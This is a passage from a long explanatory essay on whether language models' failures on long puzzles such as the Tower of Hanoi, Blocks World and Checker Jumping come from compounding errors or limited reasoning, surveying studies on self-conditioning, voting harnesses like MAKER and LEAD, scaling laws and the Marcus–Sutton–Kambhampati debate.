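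Sinha and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell because of either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was a little below its starting level, a drop caused by length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They call this self-conditioning, and they explain it by saying that a system trained to continue text in the likeliest way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. So errors are not independent here either, and the dependence makes the results worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

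Larger models lasted longer on the task but were no less prone to self-conditioning, while models with a long chain of thought did not show it. When Sinha and colleagues gave many words in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while its reasoning version R1 managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The last two are well above the 255 moves needed for eight disks, but adding numbers from a list is a different task from keeping track of three pegs.

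They also use the compounding formula to argue for scaling. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an even chance of success is ln(0.5) / ln(p). At p = 99% that is 69 steps, at 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point. The calculation relies on assumptions that their own experiment undermines, and they offer it only as an illustration. Still, it explains how a small gain on short questions can greatly increase the length at which a model fails on long ones.

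### A noise threshold instead of a constant rate

If the error rate is not constant, accuracy should fall along a different curve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) derive one in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, and test it on about 200,000 prompts. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.

They began by rejecting (1 − r)^n, which they report does not fit their data well. The formula multiplies a separate chance for each token, and they expect it to fail because errors are correlated. A language model decides how much weight to give each earlier token through a mechanism called attention, whose settings stay fixed while the model writes. If the model misreads a token near the start, the mistake affects every later step.

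Their alternative compares the real model with an imaginary one that does the task perfectly. Just before producing each token, the two models are in slightly different internal states. If the difference is small, the real model still picks the right token, because it has to choose from a fixed list and the right token is still the nearest one. Once the difference passes a threshold, it picks a wrong one. The difference arises because each step of these tasks needs only two or three earlier tokens, but the context is full of others that look just like them, and the model gives those a little weight too. This noise builds up as the task gets longer.

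An answer is perfect if the largest difference along the way stays below the threshold. Assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and grows in proportion to the length c of the task, Raju and Netrapalli get

accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The two parameters are q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that seriously compete with the right one, and r, the level of noise. Their r is a different quantity from the per-step error rate, although they use the same letter.

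The new curve has a different shape. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi they fitted q = 3.0 and r = 0.000075. Choosing the error rate in the simple formula so that the two curves agree at 115 moves gives this comparison:

| Moves | Simple formula | Raju and Netrapalli's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 78% | 99% |
| 115 | 61% | 61% |
| 230 | 37% | 14% |

Accuracy on the new curve stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly. Apple and Marcus took this kind of pattern as a sign that reasoning had failed. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, steadily accumulating noise also produces it, so the suddenness of a collapse is not evidence of its cause.

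The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding along two lists, choosing the numbers with the largest sum from a list without taking any two neighbours, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed procedure, binary addition, and multiplication. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 attempted each task with thinking switched on, usually 200 times at every length.

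In the Tower of Hanoi test, models had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk solution. The disk labels were shuffled, so that the smallest disk might be number 0 and the next one number 7, which kept models from reciting a memorized list of the usual moves. The prompt also gave a complete rule for finding each move. The position of the lowest 1 in the move number's binary form identifies the disk to move, and each disk goes round the pegs in a fixed direction. Although models only had to apply this rule, their accuracy still collapsed as the list grew, and the formula fitted the collapse.

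According to the fitted values, R1 fell to about 60% after 34 moves, Flash after 62 and Pro after 115. In Apple's test, R1 had sometimes written out all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle. The prompts differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that familiar labels helped R1, as they would if it partly remembered the solution.

On ordinary addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was switching between methods as the numbers got longer, so they made it follow one procedure digit by digit and avoided the word "addition" in the prompt. Its accuracy then followed the curve, but the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens. The formula also overestimates how well Flash reverses short lists. How the noise builds up remains unsettled, because a version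 in which the errors partly cancel fits the data equally well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred their version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

A good fit alone is weak evidence about causes, because many processes produce falling curves. Their last experiment is better evidence. If stray attention causes the errors, labelling each digit with its place should help by making similar digits easier to tell apart. They told Flash to turn the numbers into polynomials before multiplying, so that the digit in the hundreds place carried the tag x². By their fitted values, the length at which Flash got about 60% of multiplications right rose from roughly 7 digits to 16, and Flash overtook Pro, which had the ordinary prompt. Flash could already multiply, and the tags only made it easier to attend to the right digits.

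### A million moves without an error

Engineers have long known how to get reliable results from unreliable parts by repeating the work and comparing the results. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a system called MAKER. Most of them work at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company.

MAKER has the model solve the puzzle one move at a time. Each call to the model includes the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, passes that move and position to the next call and discards everything else. The model therefore has no long history that could cause errors, and no earlier reasoning to copy mistakes from.

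For every move, the software sends the model the same question in several independent calls and counts identical answers as votes. The first answer to lead every other by k votes wins. Before counting, the software discards any reply that runs over 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model rambles or garbles its answer, its reasoning has usually gone wrong. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

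The mathematics of the vote is old. Suppose a call gives the right move with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single rival. Then the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Flipping every vote in a run that ends with the right move k ahead gives a run that ends with the rival k ahead. The first run has k more right votes than wrong ones, and flipping reverses those counts, so the first run is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the odds that the right move wins the contest.

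If each call is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99), making one call per move has essentially no chance of getting through the 1,048,575 moves of the twenty-disk puzzle. If the winning move must lead by k = 3 votes, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves, and the whole solution succeeds 34% of the time. Raising the margin to k = 4 takes about one extra call per move, but the vote is then wrong only about once in a hundred million moves, and the solution succeeds 99% of the time. The margin needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task with many more moves needs only a slightly larger margin.

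The saving depends on keeping the pieces small. If each call wrote out many moves, two calls would rarely produce the same sequence, so few votes would match and the cost would rise exponentially with the size of the piece.

Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on random positions and found that they hardly changed as the number of disks grew. Small models without a chain of thought did about as well as reasoning models on single moves and cost much less. The team picked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and set k = 3, which was enough because more than 99% of the model's replies were correct. It solved the twenty-disk puzzle with no errors. Most moves needed only three votes, and one needed eighteen rounds.

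The models Apple tested failed at around eight disks, even with the pseudocode in the prompt. The models Su and colleagues tested chose one move at a time, as in MAKER, but saw the whole history of the game and got stuck in loops. MAKER removed the history and chose each move by vote, and a model weaker than many of these made over a million correct moves in a row. This makes it difficult to argue that a solution's length alone puts it beyond a language model.

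The result has two large limits. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt to separate "insights" from execution, and they assumed that somebody had already divided the task into steps. The voting also requires mostly independent errors. In two test runs over the same 10,000 positions, the model never made an error at the same position in both. In the full run, the first two votes for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and the filter on long and malformed replies removed some of these cases. A harder puzzle might produce many more such cases.

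### Steps that stay hard

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such a puzzle among those Apple used. They tested Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi, again giving the strategy in the prompt and requesting each move in a separate call. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made occasional errors throughout the solution. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

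When the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, requiring a larger voting margin makes the error more likely. If the model is right only 40% of the time and a single wrong answer gets the rest, requiring a three-vote margin picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a ten-vote margin picks it less than 2% of the time. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls can't detect the mistake and go back.

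On the hard moves, the models mostly chose the right move but then miscopied the board. When a checker joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out and return a board that was too short, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not try it. Different models also failed at different points, so the difficulty depends more on the model than on the puzzle.

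LEAD gives the model back a little context. It first asks the model for the next move many times, and takes that move if every answer agrees. If any differ, the model writes out eight moves ahead, starting from the present position and also from the one before. LEAD throws out any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. This works because a move that is hard for the model when it starts there can be easy when it starts earlier. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its worst move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

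These are the success rates for o4-mini on Checker Jumping, over 50 runs each:

| Checkers a side | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The larger puzzle in the last row was easier for LEAD than the one above it, which no formula based on length alone would predict. The difficulty depended on how bad the worst few moves were. LEAD also uses far more tokens than plain voting, about 7 million per solution against 1.5 million at 13 checkers a side. With GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers a side, it succeeded 80% of the time and used about 43 million tokens for 323 moves.

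Extra compute therefore fixes execution errors if it is used for checking and the right answer comes up often enough for a check to find it. For known methods, this contradicts the critique's third premise, that more compute does not remove the failures. It also gives some support to Marcus, who wants neural networks joined to conventional programs, because a conventional program kept track of the positions and counted the votes in MAKER and LEAD.

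These experiments don't test planning, because the researchers supplied the method in every one. None included the three-pair river crossing, where a model has to find the route itself. Voting would help there only if the model found the right route more often than any particular wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues have started on the harder problem of finding a method, with a version of MAKER that uses some model calls to propose ways to divide up a task and others to vote on the proposals. Their early results are promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, for which every model already has a method.

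## Three ways to spend more compute, and what each has fixed

Voting, longer chains of thought and repeated attempts all spend extra compute while a model is running, which researchers call inference compute. Developers can also spend more compute earlier, on pretraining or reinforcement learning, and people call all three "scaling". The critique's third premise, that more compute does not remove the reasoning failures, could be true of one kind and false of another. Researchers have now run some of the same puzzles on enough generations of models to check.

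### Pretraining and the power law

Developers measure pretraining by its loss on text the model has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls very regularly as models grow. CoRecursive, a programming podcast, reproduces their plots, in which loss follows a power law in compute, in data and in the number of parameters. A common way to write the law for compute is

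L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find a and b by fitting the curve to models they have trained. More compute shrinks only the part of the loss above L0, called the reducible loss. With b = 0.05, close to the value Kaplan and colleagues found, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute.

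Diminishing returns were therefore part of the law from the start. Companies kept paying because the curve was predictable and because small falls in loss tended to come with large gains in what models could do. Nobody has a comparable law for those gains, so knowing how far the loss will fall does not tell anyone which failures will be fixed. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and puzzles make up very little of it. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to a written-out Tower of Hanoi solution, and that a bigger model raises the probability it gives to the right token there from 90% to 99.9%. The average loss falls by about one ten-millionth, too little to notice. But if each move depends on one such token, the chance of getting all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right rises from practically zero to 77%. The loss could also fall a good deal because the model had learned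 to spell more surnames, with no improvement on Hanoi.

### Sutton's case for scaling and Marcus's case against it

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for relying on compute in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over seventy years of AI and found much the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress stalled and methods that made better use of faster computers overtook those programs. Chess programs beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, without much of what grandmasters know. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and advised researchers to stop building in their own ideas about how thinking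 works.

This argument rests on a historical pattern over decades, so it does not imply that more compute will fix a particular failure in a particular system, or that language models are the right thing to scale. Sutton himself has doubts about scaling language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they rely heavily on human knowledge, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

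Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the scaling laws track prediction rather than comprehension, which is the same gap as the one between loss and ability. He argues more broadly that each kind of scaling eventually meets diminishing returns, including the kind used for reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning gives him a good argument. Companies at first spent far less on it than on pretraining, so they could multiply its budget without adding much to the total bill. In the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, one participant suggests that this catching-up explains a recent speed-up in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The participant estimates that if the speed-up ended once the two budgets were about equal, it would be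 a one-time gain that moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths and code. Success on those is weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks it wasn't trained for, such as the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 test.

Inference compute has the most obvious limit, because someone pays for it again with every question. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reserved GPT-5 pro, "a version with extended reasoning", for its Pro subscribers (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that such spending explains the recent gains. A reader's comment there proposes checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If it does, the progress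 comes partly from spending more on each answer.

Later evidence has weakened Marcus's case most on pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, records how well the company's base models predict its own code. METR (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although the standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

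Compute alone can hardly account for that. Under the formula above, a company that had been multiplying its compute by four each year would have to multiply it by at least 4^7, or about 16,000, each year instead to make the reducible loss fall seven times as fast. Better training methods or better data must have caused much of the improvement. The figures count against the view that pretraining was finished, but they do not show that more compute alone revived it.

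### Blocks World from GPT-3 to o1

Blocks World, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple used, has the longest record of any planning test for language models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), neither GPT-3 nor its successor InstructGPT solved any problem with five blocks. On the problems InstructGPT could solve, its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers changed the worked example in the prompt. *PlanBench* (2022), from the same group at Arizona State University, turned such problems into a standard test, and even GPT-4 fell short on most of its Blocks World tasks.

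Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave a series of models the same 600 problems, which have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them, and so did GPT-4o, released a year later. Meta's LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters solved 34%, and LLaMA 3.1 with 405 billion solved 63%, the best score of any ordinary language model tested. Those two models are the closest available comparison for the effect of size alone, although their training data also differed. More pretraining helped, but models trained on a large part of the written web still failed more than a third of these problems.

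OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, solved 97.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that it was GPT-4o with reinforcement learning and a variable amount of thinking added. If they were right, the jump from 35% to 98% came with little or no extra pretraining.

The improvement did not carry over to larger puzzles. The model o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. Given 100 problems with no solution, it correctly called 27 impossible and wrote out a full plan for 54. Running it cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

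### What the chain of thought adds

Turning off a model's thinking can show what inference compute contributes. Some tests in *Think Fast* (2026) make models answer immediately. In one, models must follow a chain of references from one item to the next, and the best models reliably followed only five or six links.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the same contrast within a single model. The task gives facts that connect items in pairs, such as A with B and B with C, and asks what follows from them. DeepSeek-V3.2 could barely get beyond one link without thinking, but with thinking on it made errors only about 1% of the time, even at a problem size of 144. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers classed as a non-reasoning model, made errors about 22% of the time at that size.

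DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same pretraining in both cases, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. Reinforcement learning still plays a part, because it taught the model to use the extra tokens well. The older DeepSeek-R1's error rate also stayed below 1%, but it rose slightly as the chains grew, as one would expect if small errors add up.

### Longer plans from newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) set a much harder test. It gave the models 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight families, and no tools. A program checked every plan. The Blocks World problems had up to 477 blocks and could need plans of more than 1,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers ran conventional planners for up to 30 minutes per problem. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition.

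| Model or planner | All problems solved (of 360) | Blocks World solved (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 34 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 29 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 four months later. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement between them mainly to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. Several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. Scores dropped when the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems.

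The models were weakest where a careless move is hard to undo or many vehicles must share the work. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can get them stuck, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems and the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, which involves planning errands for planetary vehicles, they solved 16 and 31. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory.

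In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for the point at which Gemini 3 Pro breaks down. They built Blocks World problems that grow along one dimension at a time, and listed the facts about which block sits on which in scrambled order, so the model had to reconstruct the towers before it could plan.

| What grows | Problems solved | Longest valid plan |
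|---|---|---|
| Height of 12 towers, with one block to dig out | 13 of 48 | 619 steps |
| Number of towers, with one block to fetch from each | 14 of 43 | 766 steps |
| Number of towers, with two blocks to fetch from each | 18 of 50 | 1,122 steps |
| Height, number of towers and blocks to fetch, all together | 16 of 33 | 536 steps |

The totals are low because the researchers made the problems so large. When everything grew together, Gemini solved all fifteen of the smallest problems, with plans of up to 422 steps, but only one of the remaining eighteen. With the tall towers it first failed at 301 steps, succeeded intermittently up to 619, and failed on every longer plan. Gemini still has a breaking point, but at much longer plans than o1-preview, which two years earlier struggled beyond about 28 steps in the same puzzle.

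Gemini used about 47 thinking tokens for each step of the plan, whatever the size of the problem. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the moves in order, and they suspect that it fails because of a limit on how much it can think. A simple token limit does not quite explain the failures, since Corrêa and colleagues give the limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro as 65,536 thinking tokens, enough for nearly 1,400 steps at that rate.

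These problems require less planning than their length suggests. In most of them, each wanted block is in its own tower, so the model can move the blocks above it onto the table and go on to the next. When each tower held two wanted blocks, Gemini's valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The conventional planners failed much earlier than Gemini, but Bohnet and colleagues allowed them only 60 seconds for each problem.

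### Puzzles that newer models still fail

The closest thing to a repeat of Apple's tests on newer models is a paper from April 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty, and Apple had used three of the same puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models passed the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed that level, although it was the best model overall and passed about 80% of its tests. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up well, while the other four, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, often failed. Every model failed Checker Jumping by the fifth or sixth level, and only two passed even the first level of Sudoku.

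These results are hard to compare with Apple's. Utsho and colleagues report the Hanoi results by level rather than by number of disks, so the fourth level could have more or fewer disks than Apple's eight. They also grade each model only as passing or failing a level, so a single mistake may decide a result.

The paper concludes that bigger token budgets and bigger models will not by themselves produce reliable reasoning. Its experiment can't show this, because it compared six different companies' products and never raised the token budget as the puzzles grew. The paper also treats a sudden collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but its formula for the Tower of Hanoi is the simple one for compounding errors, which predicts a collapse even without shallow pattern matching.

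Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 often failed a shorter puzzle, the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid with one empty square until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves. The study used 50 random positions and did not let the models run code. GPT-5 solved 8% with a plain prompt and 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the plain prompt and none with either of the two kinds of worked example.

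They then let GPT-5 try again, up to three times, from the last legal position it had reached. They told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. Its success rate rose to 68%, and it used an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens for each puzzle it solved. So inference compute helped a great deal here, together with outside checking and a hint.

In a last test, a program listed the legal moves and GPT-5 only had to pick one at a time. It failed all 50 runs, each time returning to a position it had already visited. This resembles the loops that Su and colleagues saw on the Tower of Hanoi, but the test was harsh. Each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model could not carry a plan from one move to the next, and a single repeated position ended the run.

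GPT-5 wrote valid plans hundreds of steps long for other problems, so length can't be what made the 8-puzzle hard. A player has to look ahead in the 8-puzzle because moving one tile into place often pushes another out, whereas in Blocks World a player can always put every block on the table and rebuild from there.

GPT-5's results on grid puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) show a similar limit. For ten types of puzzle, GPT-5 solved all five examples graded "trivial", but for nine of those types it solved none of the five graded "hard". It also wrote less on some of the hard puzzles than on easier ones. In a puzzle called Galaxies, it averaged about 21,000 tokens on the easy examples, of which it solved two in five, and about 5,400 on the hard ones. Apple had seen the same drop in tokens in the models of early 2025.

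### Bubeck's claim about GPT-5.5

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called Apple's results "wrong" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). He blamed them on a quirk in how developers had trained that older generation of models. The article does not identify the quirk. Bubeck said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem, and that he would find it interesting to see the tests repeated.

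The puzzle results above don't contradict him, because they all come from models older than GPT-5.5. But nobody appears to have published results for GPT-5.5 or any later model on Apple's four puzzles. The tests are cheap, and OpenAI could run them more easily than anyone. Until someone publishes results, his statement is an employee's claim about his company's product.

Results on other tasks are mixed. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Bubeck says it did so by reasoning alone, without a proof checker. In *MechReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of 1,120 physics questions, GPT-5.5 was the strongest of nine models answering without tools. Yet in all six types of task, its accuracy was between 19.6 and 75 percentage points lower on the most complex questions than on the simplest. This is not evidence of an Apple-style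 collapse, because almost any solver does worse on harder questions and these do not ask for a long list of moves.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped to create PlanBench and doubts that reasoning models really reason, told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed the limit of how far a model's training lets it follow steps, a point on which he agrees with Bubeck. He calls this limit the "inference horizon" and says newer models have pushed it further out, though unevenly. The two disagree about what the models are doing when they succeed.

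### Why a vanished failure does not show that compute removed it

Critics who took the failures of 2025 as fixed limits were making a forecast, and cautious forecasts about AI have done badly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

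The record is a reason to be wary of claims that AI "will never" do something, but it doesn't show what caused the progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that the cause is hard to identify because companies began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning within the same few months. Epoch AI finds that capabilities sped up at around that time, although one of its four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such conditions, which would mean that progress depends on what developers train for as well as on how much compute they use.

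The puzzle results have the same problem. Between o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro, developers changed the training data, training methods and model design as well as the amount of compute. After June 2025 they also had an obvious reason to train on puzzles like Apple's. Outside the laboratory, models increasingly run inside harnesses that check their work, and Kambhampati thinks this is one reason they perform so well. Corrêa and colleagues and Bohnet and colleagues gave models no tools in their planning tests, which rules out harnesses as an explanation for those results but not the other changes.

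Only a few results isolate the effect of one use of compute. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on and off shows what inference compute adds once a model has learned to use it. Sinha and colleagues' bookkeeping task does something similar for model size, since bigger models of the same family lasted longer on it. A full test would keep the data and training method fixed, increase one use of compute at a time, and run the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and the 8-puzzle on every model in the series. Most of the critics could not afford this experiment, but it would cost AI companies little because they already train such series to fit their scaling laws.

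## General procedures or familiar patterns

A model that solves longer puzzles than its predecessor may have learned a better method, or its developers may have trained it on more puzzles of that kind. The score is the same either way. The critique's second premise favours the explanation that language models succeed by recalling similar cases rather than by applying a rule that holds for all cases. If so, a newer model has more cases to recall but is no closer to general reasoning.

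### Two ways to add

Addition illustrates the difference between applying a general procedure and recalling familiar patterns. A system could store the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. It would score 100% on any test of two-digit addition but could not solve 347 + 586. Another system might store only the sums of single digits, with and without a carried 1, which takes 200 entries, and work from right to left. It could add numbers of any length, including ones it had never encountered.

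The system that carries digits has a general procedure, a fixed series of steps that refers to placeholders ("the next digit of each number") and gives the right answer whatever fills them. The system with 10,000 sums has only stored cases. The critics have in mind a system cleverer than a table, one that finds the stored cases most like the new one and adjusts them to fit. It would do well on problems similar to its stored cases but badly on very different ones.

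A system that follows a general procedure can still make mistakes, but its error rate should depend on how many steps a problem takes, not on how familiar the problem looks. If accuracy falls as problems become less familiar while the number of steps stays the same, that is a sign that the system is recalling familiar patterns.

People use both general procedures and familiar patterns. Most adults know 7 + 8 by heart but have to work out 347 + 586. Models may also use both, as Raju and Netrapalli suspected of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

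### Marcus's training space

Marcus set out the older version of the claim in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). One of his examples is a simple neural network that learns to copy rows of binary digits but is trained only on rows that end in 0, such as 1010 and 0100. A person who saw those examples would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network gives 1110. Each output learns its own connections, so the last output, which has only had to produce 0, can't use what the others learned about copying a 1.

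Marcus calls the range of cases covered in training the "training space". He argues that networks of this sort do poorly outside it because they have no operation that applies to a variable, such as "copy x, whatever x is". He accepts that a network with such operations would not have this problem.

Today's language models would pass his copying test. They apply the same weights at every position in a text, and copying an earlier token is one of the easiest operations for attention. Passing wouldn't settle the wider claim, because nobody can say what lies outside the training space of a model trained on much of the web. A failure may show that a problem was outside that space, but a critic can explain any success by saying the problem was inside it. Testing the claim requires deciding in advance what counts as unfamiliar.

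### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models get their answers by "approximate retrieval." A database returns a matching record or nothing, but a language model, on his account, always returns something, assembled from text that resembles the question and the kind of answer that usually follows. He told Quanta Magazine that this lies between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He compares the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the words matter less for their meaning than for making the right answer a more likely continuation.

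This would explain his "inference horizon", because a model could imitate the steps of a solution only for about as long as training had prepared it to. A model following a true procedure would have no such horizon, though it could still make slips. Both accounts predict a collapse on long puzzles, so the Tower of Hanoi results can't show which is right. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do worse when the disks were relabelled, which fits Kambhampati's account a little better.

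Kaj Sotala gives a similar account in a 2025 post on LessWrong, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. He gave several early-2025 models a sliding puzzle with three empty squares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves, and pieces disappeared from its diagrams and reappeared. When he instead began by asking how to find the shortest solution to such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle next, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer. The model could describe a working method but did not use it when given only the puzzle.

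Sotala quotes fellow forum member Thane Ruthenis, who thinks that AI models retrieve the closest template problem, fill in some details and solve that, whereas people can build a new model of the problem. Sotala adds that he will not change his mind at all if later models pass all his tests, since developers can train for any particular test. That is reasonable for the tests he published, but applying it to every success would make the view impossible to refute. It should therefore be tested on problems that nobody could have trained the models for.

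### Changing the surface and keeping the structure

Researchers can define what counts as unfamiliar before a test by taking a problem that models solve and changing only its surface details. The new version has the same logic and number of steps, so a model that follows a general procedure should do as well as before, while a model that relies on recall should do worse because the new version resembles fewer stored cases.

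Kambhampati's group disguised Blocks World. Their Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words, so the player "attacks" and "overcomes" blocks instead of picking them up and stacking them. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it never uses the meanings of the names. Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on 600 short problems. No ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised version, although LLaMA 3.1 solved 63% of the originals. The reasoning model o1-preview fell from 98% to about 53%. Because the disguised puzzles might have leaked into its training data, the researchers also tested it with random strings of letters in place of the words, and it solved 37%.

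Those results looked like strong support for the premise in 2024, but the drop has since become much smaller. In the harder planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and 231 with random names.

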